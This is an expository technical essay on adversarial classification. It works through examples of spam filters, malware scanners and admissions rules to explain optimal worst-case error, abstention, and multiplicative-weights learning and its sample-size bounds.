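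Suppose that 10% of all messages are harmless ones that arrive blank by accident, and that these come out of the 25% that were c. A filter that treats blanks as spam now has an error of 0.10 against the spammer. A filter that lets blanks through has an error of 0.30, because the spammer blanks all his spam. Treating blanks as spam is still better, but it no longer has zero error. If more than 30% of messages were harmless blanks, letting blanks through would be better.

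*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in college admissions. American applicants can submit a score from either the SAT or the ACT, and those who took both may hide the worse result. If everyone took both tests, a college could reject any application missing a score. But some applicants take only one, and the college can't distinguish an applicant who hid a low SAT score from one who never took the SAT. In the paper's example, the college would like to accept applicants who took only the ACT and did well, but not those who also have a low SAT score. Since the second group can hide that score and look like the first, the college must accept both groups or neither. The rule with the fewest errors accepts exactly those who report a high SAT score, so it wrongly rejects good applicants who took only the ACT.

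When the distribution of applicants is known, Krishnaswamy and colleagues find the best rule by computing a minimum cut in a network of pipes, much like the one for the conflict graph. The unlimited pipes, which represented conflicts there, now run from each full record to every record an applicant could produce from it by leaving things out. They prevent the college from rejecting a full record while accepting a reduced version of it. Applicants leave things out only when they gain from it, so the college doesn't have to allow for a deserving applicant who hides a high score, whereas the zero-sum adversary could hide that score too.

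The sender also has to know how the predictor will interpret erased entries. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) compares people who know the current classifier with people who can only react to a weighted average of past ones. Keeping the classifier secret can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor as large as the number of different records that people can alter to look the same. If everyone can submit the same blank record, that number includes every possible record.

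## Why a low optimal error can still mean poor performance

When Feige and colleagues call a predictor ε-optimal, they compare it with the best possible predictor, however bad that one is. If two labels are equally common and the adversary can blank every input, the optimal error is 1/2. Useless predictors are then optimal, including one that ignores the input and tosses a coin and one that always gives the same label.

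When the altered inputs carry no information about the label and the two labels are equally common, the optimal error is 1/2, which at least shows that something is wrong. If one label is rare, the optimal error can be close to zero even though the same information has been lost.

### One malicious file in a hundred

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and the adversary can turn any file into the same blank. The optimal error equals the base-rate error, which is 1%. Let b be the probability that the scanner flags a blank as malicious. If the adversary blanks everything, the error is

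0.01(1 − b) + 0.99b = 0.01 + 0.98b

Only b = 0 brings this down to 1%, so every optimal scanner lets every blank through, and the adversary can get all 100 malicious files past it. The scanner is still right about 99% of files. But it misses every malicious file while making no errors on harmless ones, so its error averaged over the two classes is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Near-optimal scanners are hardly better. With ε = 0.005, half the optimal error, b can be at most 0.005/0.98, or about 0.5%, so the adversary can still expect to get more than 99 of the 100 malicious files through. A scanner that flagged half of all blanks would have a worst-case error of at least 50%.

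An optimal error of 1% is also compatible with a very good scanner. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 files are malicious, and the adversary can make only 100 of them indistinguishable from 100 harmless ones. The optimal error is again 1%, but an optimal scanner misses at most 2% of the malicious files.

An adversary who can only blur the difference between the classes has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose 10% of files are malicious and the scanner takes one measurement of each file. The measurements follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for malicious files and on −2 for harmless ones. The adversary can shift any measurement by up to r, and the scanner flags a file if the result exceeds a threshold t. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the optimal classifiers for Gaussian classes of unequal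 size. In this example the best threshold is

t = ln(0.9/0.1) / (2(2 − r))

This threshold is 0.55 without an adversary and 1.10 for r = 1. It rises because the adversary brings the classes closer together, which makes a measurement weaker evidence, so the rarity of malicious files matters more. The table shows the results at thresholds of 0, 0.55 and 1.10 when the adversary's reach is 1.

| Threshold | Malicious files missed, no adversary | Malicious files missed, worst case | Harmless files flagged, worst case | Worst-case error |
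|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (lowest clean error) | 7% | 33% | 6% | 8.7% |
| 1.10 (lowest worst-case error) | 18% | 54% | 2% | 7.0% |
| 0 (equal error in both classes) | 2% | 16% | 16% | 15.9% |

The optimal error is only 7.0%, yet the adversary can get more than half of the malicious files past the optimal scanner. Even without an attack, that scanner misses more malicious files than one designed to handle only unaltered files. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) separates this effect from the overall loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. Class imbalance raises the robust classifier's error on unaltered inputs from the rare class and lowers it on those from the common class.

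Without an adversary, the lowest possible clean error in such a model falls as the classes become more unequal in size, because guessing the more common label is right more often. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that the clean error of the worst-case-optimal classifier can rise instead. In the scanner example with r = 1.5, this error is 2.3% if half the files are malicious and 3.9% if 30% are.

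### Why optimal predictors give up on some inputs

The linear program for three or more labels, which also covers two, shows which inputs an optimal predictor abandons. Its q is the guaranteed probability of a correct answer for each clean input, and the weights y in its dual give each input a total of at least its own probability p. For any predictor and any such weights,

p·q ≤ (Bᵀy)·q = y·(Bq) ≤ sum of all y(e)

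If the predictor and the weights are both optimal, the two ends are equal, so both inequalities must be equalities. The first is an equality only if every input either receives weight equal to its probability or has q = 0. Therefore, as Dai and colleagues point out, if some optimal solution of the dual gives an input more weight than its probability, every optimal predictor gives that input q = 0.

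In the example with 100 malicious files, each file has probability 0.0001. Pair each malicious file with 99 harmless ones, using each harmless file once, and give each of the 9,900 pairs a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.99, which is the best accuracy that any scanner can guarantee, so this solution is optimal. Each harmless file receives a weight equal to its probability, which is exactly what is required, but each malicious file receives 99 times the required weight. Every optimal scanner therefore guarantees zero accuracy on the malicious files. Because of this surplus, a malicious file would have to count 99 times as much as a harmless one before an optimal scanner could treat blanks differently.

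A classifier can sometimes lower its worst-case error by never predicting a certain label, even if that label is not very rare. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The classifier with the lowest clean error gives the middle label to inputs near the middle, but its worst-case error is higher than that of a classifier that never uses the label. This is because protecting the middle class requires giving its label to a whole zone of inputs, and the adversary can push inputs from both neighbouring classes into that zone. Dobriban and colleagues also found that with three classes, a small change in the data or the adversary's reach can change the optimal classifier abruptly.

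Leaving out the training inputs that no predictor can protect can increase a network's loss under attack. Dai and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without the pictures whose q in the optimal solution was below 1. Its loss under attack, measured over all the training pictures including the dropped ones, was 0.64, compared with 0.57 when they trained on everything.

### Optimal predictors with very different clean errors

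If q = 0, the predictor guarantees nothing about that input under attack. It may still label the input correctly when the adversary does not alter it, but optimal predictors differ greatly in whether they do.

In the six-message game with a blank, the cautious filter, which answers "spam" only to d, e and f, achieves the optimal error of 0.30. So does a filter that always answers "harmless". But when the adversary does nothing, the cautious filter makes no errors, while the other is still wrong on 30% of messages.

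These are the extremes of a larger set. An optimal filter has to answer "harmless" to everything that a harmless message can become, but it can give either answer at d, e and f. There are therefore eight optimal deterministic filters, with clean errors ranging from 0 to 0.30. They all have the same worst-case error, so we can't use the optimal error to choose between them. The choice matters when the adversary can't alter every message. If it can reach only a random tenth of them, the filter that classifies unaltered spam correctly has an error of at most 3%, while the filter at the other extreme still has an error of 30%.

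*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example with continuous data. The rare class has probability 0.10 and is spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. The common class has probability 0.90 and lies on both sides of it, out to −1 and 1. The adversary can move an input by up to 1/8. Always giving the common label is optimal, with a worst-case error of 0.10. Giving the rare label between −1/8 and 1/8 and the common label elsewhere is also optimal, because the adversary can't move common inputs past the edge of that zone but can move almost every rare input out of it. The worst-case error is still 0.10, but half of the rare class gets the correct label when there is no attack, so the clean error falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

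Under Frank's definition of uniqueness, all these predictors are equivalent, since every choice of labels inside the zone is optimal. This suits her aim of describing the boundaries of optimal classifiers and the conditions under which training finds them. She also notes that optimal classifiers can differ in clean error, and that choosing carefully among them could reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In the follow-up paper *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the optimal classifiers range from a "minimal" one to a "maximal" one, which differ only at received inputs for which an optimal attack makes both labels equally likely.

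A sensible approach is therefore to find the lowest worst-case error and then, among the predictors that reach it, choose the one with the lowest clean error. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that predictors with the same, lowest possible clean error can differ in their error under attack, so testing on clean inputs alone can't distinguish them.

Sometimes the predictor can minimise both errors at once, as in the six-message game with a blank, but in other cases it has to choose between them. With two equally common Gaussian classes whose spread is the same in every direction, one classifier minimises both errors when the adversary can move inputs only a limited Euclidean distance. Dobriban and colleagues proved that if one class is more common than the other, no classifier minimises both, however much data or computing power is available.

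### Giving misses and false alarms different costs

The scanner failed to detect malicious files because it treated a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss has a loss of 200 and a false alarm a loss of 1. We can still use the conflict graph if we multiply each input's probability by the loss from an error on it. The malicious files then have a total weight of 0.01 × 200 = 2 and the harmless ones 0.99, so the minimum-weight vertex cover consists of the harmless files. The best guarantee is an average loss of 0.99 per file, which a scanner can achieve by flagging everything. This becomes the best strategy once a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which matches the 99-fold surplus in the dual program.

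The new figure makes the loss of information obvious. Without the adversary, the cost would be zero. With it, the scanner can guarantee no more than a device that never looks at the files. But the scanner still can't tell which blanks are malicious. If it flags all 10,000 files, 1% of the flagged files are malicious, the same as before the scan. (A scanner that flags only blanks and recognisably malicious files gives the same guarantee and makes no errors when there is no attack, so it is the better choice.)

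It is quicker to compare the optimal error with the base-rate error. Both are 1% for the scanner, so in the worst case examining the files makes it no more accurate than ignoring them. When half the files were malicious and the adversary could disguise only 100 of them, the optimal error was 1% and the base-rate error was 50%. This comparison doesn't require deciding how bad each kind of error is, but it can also miss something important, as three different adversaries show.

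| Files that the adversary can blank | Base-rate error | Optimal error | Lowest guaranteed cost if a miss costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| The 100 malicious files and 200 harmless ones | 1% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Only the 100 malicious files | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The first two adversaries force the same minimum number of errors, but the second leaves a great deal of information intact, because it can never blank 9,700 of the harmless files. By flagging blanks, the scanner can catch every malicious file with at most 200 false alarms. A scanner that minimises errors lets the blanks through, since 100 misses are fewer than 200 false alarms. The optimal error can therefore equal the base-rate error even when the adversary hasn't erased everything.

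### Guarantees for each class

A user who can't say how much each kind of error matters can set separate limits on the worst-case share of malicious files that the scanner misses and the worst-case share of harmless files that it flags. These limits don't depend on how common each class is, so they remain valid if malicious files become more common.

If the adversary can blank every file, the scanner cannot guarantee both few misses and few false alarms. When the scanner flags a blank file with probability b, the adversary can make it miss at least 1 − b of the malicious files and flag at least b of the harmless ones, so the two worst-case shares add up to at least 1. A scanner that guarantees to miss at most 10% of malicious files can therefore be made to flag at least 90% of harmless ones. If it flags blank files half the time and the adversary blanks everything, it misses 50 of 100 malicious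 files and flags 4,950 of 9,900 harmless ones on average.

For other adversaries, the optimal error for equally common classes is (1 − C)/2, where C is the transport cost between the two classes. The two shares must therefore add up to at least 1 − C. In the six-message game without a blank, this sum is about 0.40. The optimal filter can miss a third of the spam and block one in fourteen harmless messages, even though its overall error is 0.15.

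Per-class limits help when enough information remains. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from 1.10 to 0 lowers the worst-case share of missed malicious files from 54% to 16%, but it raises the share of harmless files flagged from 2% to 16% and more than doubles the overall error. Whether this is an improvement depends on the relative severity of the two errors, which per-class limits reflect only indirectly.

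### Letting the predictor abstain

Another remedy is to let the predictor decline to answer, which researchers call classification with a reject option or selective classification. Suppose the scanner can abstain at a loss of c per file. When the adversary can blank every file, the lowest average loss the scanner can guarantee is the smallest of three numbers: the loss from letting all blanks through, the loss from flagging them all, and c. If every error has a loss of 1, these are 0.01, 0.99 and c, so abstaining helps only if c is below 0.01. If a miss instead has a loss of 200, they are 2, 0.99 and c. With c = 0.2, abstaining then lowers the guaranteed loss from 0.99 to 0.2.

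The adversary has then prevented the scanner from giving any answer. If an analyst can examine the original files, the penalty of 0.2 for not answering may realistically cover the cost of her time. But if she receives only the same blanks, she faces the scanner's original problem, and the total loss is at least 0.2 + 0.99.

The way we count abstentions can also hide the damage. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a learner that labels a long sequence of inputs, some of them corrupted. Its measure of abstention error counts only abstentions on uncorrupted inputs, and the paper finds a trade-off between this error and the number of wrong answers. If no file is blank before corruption, a scanner that abstains on every blank has zero abstention error. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a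 stricter goal that allows no wrong answers and limits the total number of abstentions. That total would include all 10,000 abstentions that an adversary can force on the same scanner.

Abstaining also works less well if the predictor can't detect that an input has changed. With the yes-or-no records that the adversary may flip or leave alone, the predictor can avoid all errors only by abstaining on every record, including the unaltered ones.

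### A second source that the adversary can't alter

Error weights, class limits and abstention change how the predictor responds to a blank, but it needs other information to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. Suppose the scanner also receives a report on each file's sender, and the adversary can't alter the report. The report flags 90% of malicious files and 5% of harmless ones.

When the adversary blanks every file, the scanner can now flag exactly the files with an alarm. It misses 10 malicious files and flags 495 harmless ones. If a miss counts as a loss of 200 and a wrongly flagged file as 1, the total loss is 2,000 + 495, or about 0.25 per file, compared with 0.99 without the reports. No scanner can guarantee a lower loss, because the adversary can always blank every file and leave the scanner with only the reports.

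The optimal error doesn't improve. Among the files with an alarm, 90 are malicious and 495 are harmless, so a scanner that minimises the number of errors still lets all of these files through and makes 100 errors in total. A developer who judged the reports by the optimal error would conclude that they were worthless, although they cut the guaranteed loss by three quarters.

A source that the adversary partly controls can still help the predictor if it has to be truthful. For their lower bound, Dai and colleagues used an easier game in which the predictor also receives a list of labels that includes the correct one. Shortening this list never raises the optimal error, and a list with one label lowers it to zero. In the triangle whose three inputs can all collide, a list of two labels lowers the optimal error from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the adversary chooses the list. If the game has only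 two labels, a list of two gives the predictor no information.

### The question that the loss asks

The optimal error of 1% is still the lowest error rate a scanner can guarantee. If a miss and a false alarm really are equally bad, letting 100 malicious files through is much better than stopping 9,900 harmless ones. But it is a mistake to treat the 1% as a measure of something else, such as how many malicious files will get through.

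Dai and colleagues value the optimal error as a benchmark because no classifier can have a lower error. It lets developers measure progress without waiting for the next attack to break the latest defence. The benchmark is most useful when the optimal error is high, because better training can't then solve the problem. A low optimal error doesn't guarantee good performance, even for a classifier that achieves it, and trained classifiers can have errors far above it.

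The choice of loss also determines whether an optimal predictor can give an input's correct label zero probability. Cross-entropy loss is −ln v when the predictor gives the correct label probability v, so it grows without limit as v approaches zero. A predictor that minimises the number of errors, by contrast, may give a label probability zero. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* explains this difference by comparing the problem to dividing money among several parties. Each clean input is a party, and its share is the probability of a correct answer that the predictor guarantees for it. Minimising errors maximises the total of the shares, even if some parties get nothing. Minimising cross-entropy maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares, so the loss is infinite if any party gets nothing.

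If the adversary can blank every file, a scanner that minimises cross-entropy gives each blank a 1% probability of being malicious. If the adversary can blank only the 100 malicious files and 200 harmless ones, the probability rises to 1/3. A scanner that minimises the number of errors lets blanks through in both cases. The cross-entropy scanner recovers no more information about an individual blank, but its output distinguishes the two cases, and a user can combine that probability with how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be.

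## Learning a near-optimal predictor from clean examples

The calculations so far used the true frequency of each input, but a developer usually has only a sample. In the learning setting of Feige and colleagues, the distribution D is unknown, and the learner (the procedure that chooses the predictor) receives a sample S of clean inputs, with the correct label and corruption set of each. It must choose a rule from a class H, or a mixture of such rules, and the adversary acts only after training. The aim is a worst-case error at most ε above error*, the optimal error for mixtures of rules in H.

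The learner needs the corruption sets only during training. The finished predictor applies its rules directly to z, unlike the local algorithm for the vertex cover, which had to list the clean inputs that could have become z.

Ordinary machine learning often looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). An ERM oracle for H takes any set of labelled examples, each with a weight, and returns the rule in H whose errors have the lowest total weight. Feige and colleagues treat the oracle as a black box, so anyone who can solve the ordinary learning problem for H can also solve the adversarial one by calling the oracle many times on differently weighted data.

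### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The algorithm plays the game repeatedly on the sample, with a simulated adversary whose strategy changes after each round.

1. Give each possible corruption z of each example x a weight of 1.
2. For each example separately, divide the weights of its corruptions by their sum. The results are the adversary's probabilities P_x(z).
3. Build a training set that contains every corruption z with the label of the clean input it came from and the weight P_x(z). Ask the oracle for the best rule on this set and call it h_t, where t is the number of the round.
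4. Multiply the weight of each corruption that h_t gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone.
5. Go back to step 2 until T rounds are complete.

The predictor is the average of h_1, …, h_T. For each received input, it picks one of the T rules at random and gives that rule's answer, so it is more likely to use a rule that the oracle chose in many rounds. Averaging the adversary's probabilities over the T rounds gives a near-optimal strategy for the adversary.

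The averaging is essential. If the simulated manager in the bonus example always chose the alteration that most harmed the firm's latest rule, he would understate hours against the hours rule, and the firm would switch to the project rule. He would then understate contributions, the firm would switch back, and so on forever. Whenever the firm stopped, its last rule would have a worst-case error of 50% or 60%, whereas an even mixture of the two rules guarantees an error of at most 35%.

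### Three rounds on ten employees

Suppose the sample has ten employees, in the same proportions as before. Four deserve a bonus. The manager can understate their hours, understate their contributions or leave their records alone. He can't alter the other six records, on which the hours rule makes one error and the project rule makes two. With η = 1/2, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | P(hours understated) | P(contributions understated) | Expected errors, hours rule | Expected errors, project rule | Oracle's choice |
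|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 | hours |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 2.71 | 3.14 | hours |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 3.12 | 2.94 | project |

In round 1, all three of the manager's options for the four deserving employees have weight 1. The oracle returns the hours rule, which fails only when the manager understates hours. The weight of understating hours therefore rises to 1.5, and its probability rises to 1.5/3.5. After round 2 its weight is 2.25, and the project rule becomes the better reply.

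The average of the three rules uses the hours rule with probability 2/3. Its worst-case error, 40%, is an upper limit on the optimal error for this sample. The adversary's average strategy understates hours with probability 0.43 and contributions with probability 0.28. The best reply to it is the hours rule, whose error of 27% is a lower limit on the optimal error, which is 35%. After 100 rounds, the oracle has chosen the hours rule 51 times, and the limits are 33.9% and 35.3%. A developer can calculate both limits during training and stop when they are close enough. With η fixed at 1/2, the lower limit never quite reaches 35%, so closing the rest of the gap requires a smaller η.

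### How many rounds are enough

The proof follows the total weight of a single example's corruptions. This total starts at m, the size of the largest corruption set. If the round's rule errs on the example with probability F under the adversary's current strategy, the total grows by a factor of 1 + ηF. Now let M be the number of rounds in which the rules got one particular corruption wrong. The weight of that corruption alone is (1 + η)^M, and the total can't be smaller than this. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η² gives

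M/T ≤ (average of F over the rounds) + η + (ln m)/(ηT)

If we choose the most harmful corruption of each example and average over the sample, the left side becomes the worst-case error of the final predictor on the sample. The average of F is at most the optimal error for the sample, because in every round the oracle gave the best reply to a known adversary. The last two terms are smallest when η = √(ln m / T), so

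worst-case error on S ≤ optimal error on S + 2√(ln m / T)

It follows that T ≥ 4 ln m / ε² rounds are enough for an excess of at most ε.

Feige and colleagues' published theorem requires more rounds. It states that both strategies are ε-optimal when T ≥ 4|S| ln m / ε², and Attias and colleagues repeat this figure. The factor |S| arises because the proof sums the losses of all the examples. Near the end, Feige and colleagues assume that the total number of errors over T rounds is at most T, but with |S| examples it can be as large as |S|T. With the correct limit, the summed loss exceeds its optimum by at most 2|S|√(ln m / T). Dividing by |S| gives the same excess as above for the average loss. The published number of rounds is therefore sufficient if ε refers to an error rate, but |S| times larger than necessary. If ε referred to the summed loss, the published number would be |S| times too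 small.

*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2024) reaches the smaller count by dividing by the sample size in this way. For 10,000 examples with ten corruptions each and ε = 0.05, the count is about 3,700 oracle calls instead of 37 million.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of m, but the work in each round grows with m itself, because every corruption has its own weight. For the picture of 784 pixels whose brightness can shift by 8 levels, ln m is about 2,200. About 3.6 million rounds would therefore be enough for ε = 0.05, but each round would have to update 17^784 weights.

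The oracle can also be hard to compute, since finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. Practical programs therefore only approximate it. The proof still holds if the oracle's answers are always within γ of the best, and the approximation then adds at most γ to the final error.

### From the sample to new inputs

A predictor that does well on the altered versions of its training examples may still do badly on new inputs. Feige and colleagues rule this out for a sufficiently large sample. If

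|S| ≥ (1/ε⁴) log(|H|/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case error on the sample is within ε of the worst-case error on new inputs, for every average of rules from H. The formula leaves out constant factors. With a million rules, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, it gives about 2.7 million examples.

The fourth power comes from the mixtures. For a finite class of single rules, a sample size proportional to 1/ε² is enough. There are infinitely many mixtures, so the proof replaces each one by a short average of roughly 1/ε² rules that gives almost the same predictions, and then counts the short averages. Their number is |H| raised to a power of about 1/ε², which adds another factor of 1/ε² to the sample size. (The short average has to agree with the mixture on all m corruptions of an input at once, so the argument seems to need a further factor of about ln m, which the published bound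 omits.)

The bound is useless if H is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers. Attias and colleagues replaced log |H| by the VC dimension, VC(H), which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane this number is 3, although there are infinitely many lines. Their 2018 bound is

|S| proportional to (1/ε²)( m log m · VC(H) + log(1/δ) )

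Halving ε now requires four times as many examples instead of sixteen, but the size of the corruption sets enters the bound.

The original proof has an invalid step: it bounds a sum of terms with random signs by making every term larger, which is valid only for the terms with a plus sign. A 2021 revision replaces m log m · VC(H) in the bound with √(m·VC(H)) and further logarithms. This can't be right as a sample size, because when m = 1 there is no adversary, and ordinary learning is known to need a number of examples proportional to VC(H), not to its square root. If the square root belongs in the error bound instead, the required sample size is again about m·VC(H)/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

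Other results depend much less on m. Attias and colleagues cite a bound from *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) that depends on m only through its logarithm. Ahmadi and colleagues also have a logarithmic bound, for predictors that take a majority vote among the rules the algorithm has found. The table leaves out constants, the terms for δ and some slowly growing factors.

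| Result | Sample size | Type of predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Feige and colleagues | log \|H\| / ε⁴ | mixtures from a finite class |
| Attias and colleagues, 2018 | m log m · VC(H) / ε² | mixtures from a finite or infinite class |
| Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro | log m · VC(H) / ε² | may lie outside H |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | (log m)² · VC(H) / ε⁴ | majority votes of rules in H |

Increasing m from a thousand to a million multiplies m log m by 2,000 but (log m)² by only 4.

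The ε in all these results is a distance from a benchmark that more data can't lower. If the adversary can blank every input and two labels are equally common, a larger sample will only bring the predictor's worst-case error closer to 50%. The benchmark also depends on H. In the earlier example with three points on a line, the algorithm would approach an error of 3/4, although a predictor outside H achieves 1/2.

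### Why training once on every altered copy can fail

A simpler method is to add every possible corruption to the training set, each with the correct label, and call the oracle once. This works if some rule in H labels every copy correctly, because the oracle then finds a rule with no errors. Ahmadi and colleagues gave an example showing that the method can fail badly when no such rule exists.

The paper's example, here with ten examples of each label instead of n, has the positive examples at 1 on a line and the negative ones at −1. The class H contains the threshold rules, which label every point at or above some threshold as positive. Each example has ten corruptions, located as follows.

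| Examples | Location of their corruptions |
|---|---|
| 9 negative | all at −0.75 |
| 1 negative | all at 0 |
| 9 positive | one at 0, nine at 0.75 |
| 1 positive | all at 0.75 |

The only difficult point is 0, where there are ten negative copies and nine positive ones. A threshold just above 0 misclassifies the nine positive copies, and one just below 0 misclassifies the ten negative copies. The oracle minimizes the number of misclassified copies, so it puts the threshold above 0. But those nine copies come from nine different examples, and the adversary needs only one misclassified copy of an example to cause an error on it, so the worst-case error is 9/20, or 45%. With the threshold below 0, all ten misclassified copies come from a single example, so the worst-case error is 1/20, or 5%. With n examples of each label, the worst-case error of the rule the oracle chooses is n − 1 times that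 of the best rule.

A single call to the oracle minimises the number of wrong copies, but the worst-case error depends on the number of examples with at least one wrong copy. The multiplicative weights correct for this. If each example's corruption set also includes the original, every copy starts with probability 1/11, and the oracle makes the same mistake in the first round. With η = 1/2, the probability of each of the nine misclassified positive copies then rises to 1.5/11.5, or 0.13, which gives them a total weight of 1.17. The ten negative copies at 0 have a total weight of 0.91, which can never exceed 1 because they all belong to one example. The oracle therefore puts the threshold below 0 from the second round on. The average predictor has a worst-case error of 9% after ten rounds and 5.4% after a hundred.

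No predictor can achieve an error below 5% on this sample. The negative example that conflicts with nine positive ones forms a vertex cover by itself, with weight 1/20.

### One classifier instead of an average

The guarantee for the average predictor assumes that the adversary can't see which rule the predictor will draw, but some applications need a single deterministic classifier. Ahmadi and colleagues were interested in patch attacks, in which an attacker sticks a small patch on an object to fool an image classifier. The number of possible patch designs is exponential. PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, deals with this by covering part of the image with one mask and then adding a second. If the first mask hides the patch, the classifier should give the same answer wherever the second mask goes. The defence works if the classifier labels the clean image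 correctly under every pair of masks.

The pairs of masks can therefore replace the patches as the corruption set. With 36 mask positions there are 630 pairs, few enough for the algorithm to keep a weight for each. But the defence compares a single classifier's predictions on many masked copies, so this classifier has to be right on all of them.

Ahmadi and colleagues take a majority vote of h_1, …, h_T. If the vote is wrong on some corruption, at least half of the rules are wrong on it, so the average predictor has a loss of at least 1/2 there. The vote's worst-case error is therefore at most twice the average predictor's. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, on new inputs, the vote's worst-case error is at most twice the lowest worst-case error of any single rule in H, plus ε. This bound is useful if the best rule has an error of 1%, but not if that error is 50% or more, because the bound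 is then at least 100%.

In the bonus example, a majority vote removes the whole benefit of mixing. After 100 rounds the vote is 51 to 49 for the hours rule, so the firm would always use that rule, and its worst-case error would be 50% instead of 35.3%.

The same paper adds an outer layer of weights to protect groups of inputs, such as neighbouring frames in a self-driving car's video, where an average error of 1% could be dangerous if the errors all occurred together. After each outer round, the groups on which the predictor did well lose weight, so the next round concentrates on the others. The paper states that, averaged over the rounds, each group's error on the sample is at most ε above the lowest worst-group error that a single rule can achieve. The proof assumes that a majority vote's error is no higher than the average error of its members, but it can be twice as high. The proof holds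 if each round keeps the average predictor instead of the vote.

Ahmadi and colleagues present the algorithm as proof that ordinary ERM is enough for robust learning if it is called in the right way. They caution that they are not recommending the method for neural networks, since large networks can already fit very complex rules and it isn't clear that combining several would help.

### When the predictor has to leave the class

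Montasser and colleagues also show that any class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that some of these classes require an "improper" learner, one that may output a predictor outside H. Ordinary learning of these classes doesn't require one, because with enough data the rule in H with the fewest errors on the sample performs nearly as well as the best rule in H.

This obstacle can't arise when every corruption set has at most m members. On a sample of s examples, a rule's pattern of successes and failures under attack depends only on the labels it gives to the s·m corrupted copies. If H has VC dimension v, its rules can label these copies in only about (s·m)^v ways, while there are 2^s patterns of success and failure. Once s is much larger than v log m, most patterns are impossible, so a rule can't do well on the sample under attack merely by chance. A learner that picks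 the single rule with the lowest worst-case error on the sample will then also do well on new inputs. With infinite corruption sets, such as balls in continuous space, this counting argument gives no bound, and learning within the class can fail.

The multiplicative-weights algorithm already goes slightly outside the class H, since an average or majority vote of rules in H usually isn't in H. This lets it use an ordinary oracle. Finding the single rule in H with the lowest worst-case error would require an oracle that accounts for the adversary, which is a stronger assumption.

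### An adversary who changes one bit

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) contains a result that seems to contradict these guarantees. If the adversary can change a single bit of the input, no learner can robustly learn any non-trivial class of rules for every data distribution from a reasonable number of examples. Yet only d + 1 inputs differ from a given d-bit input in at most one bit, so m is small and the bounds above are favourable.

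The two results define errors differently. In the negative result, the predictor must give the label that the true rule assigns to the altered input, f(z). Suppose nearly every clean input is 000, with label 0, and two possible true rules agree on 000 but disagree on 001. The learner can't tell from examples of 000 which rule is correct, but the adversary can turn every 000 into 001. In the game with corruption sets, the correct answer is f(x), the label of the clean input. A 001 that started as 000 has label 0 under either rule, so the learner knows the right label for every altered copy of its training examples.

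Whether the target should be f(x) or f(z) depends on the application. If a manager falsifies an employee's hours, the employee still deserves the same bonus, so f(x) is the correct target. If altering the input changes the correct answer, f(z) is the better target, but clean examples may then provide too little information about the altered inputs.

### How fast the error can fall

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies how quickly any learner can approach its benchmark when the predictor may use any rule. Inputs are points in a d-dimensional unit cube, and the adversary can move each by at most r. The label can be random, so even the lowest possible clean error may be above zero. The problem's difficulty depends on the smoothness β, which is higher if the probability of label 1 varies more gradually between neighbouring inputs, and the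 margin exponent α, which is higher if fewer inputs have a probability close to 1/2.

Zhang and colleagues measure the excess of the worst-case error over the lowest possible clean error. This differs from the ε of the earlier results, which is an excess over the optimal error. The new excess has two parts:

(worst-case error − optimal error) + (optimal error − lowest clean error)

Only the first part can shrink as the sample grows. When the smoothness is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1, the lowest excess that any learner can guarantee over the whole family of distributions is, apart from constants,

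|S|^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The second term doesn't depend on |S|. It is the largest gap between the optimal error and the lowest clean error in the family, so it would remain even if the learner had the exact distribution. When αβ is above 1, this term is proportional to r.

For example, with d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the two terms are |S|^(−1/2) and r^(3/4). If the adversary's reach r is 0.01 and the sample has 1,000 examples, both terms are about 0.032. Increasing the sample to a million examples reduces the first term to 0.001 but does not change the second.

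The second term comes from the inputs near a decision boundary. If a predictor gives both labels within distance r of an input, the adversary can make it wrong whatever the true label is. Zhang and colleagues prove that the excess error under attack is at least half the sum of the excess clean error and the probability of such an input, and at most the full sum.

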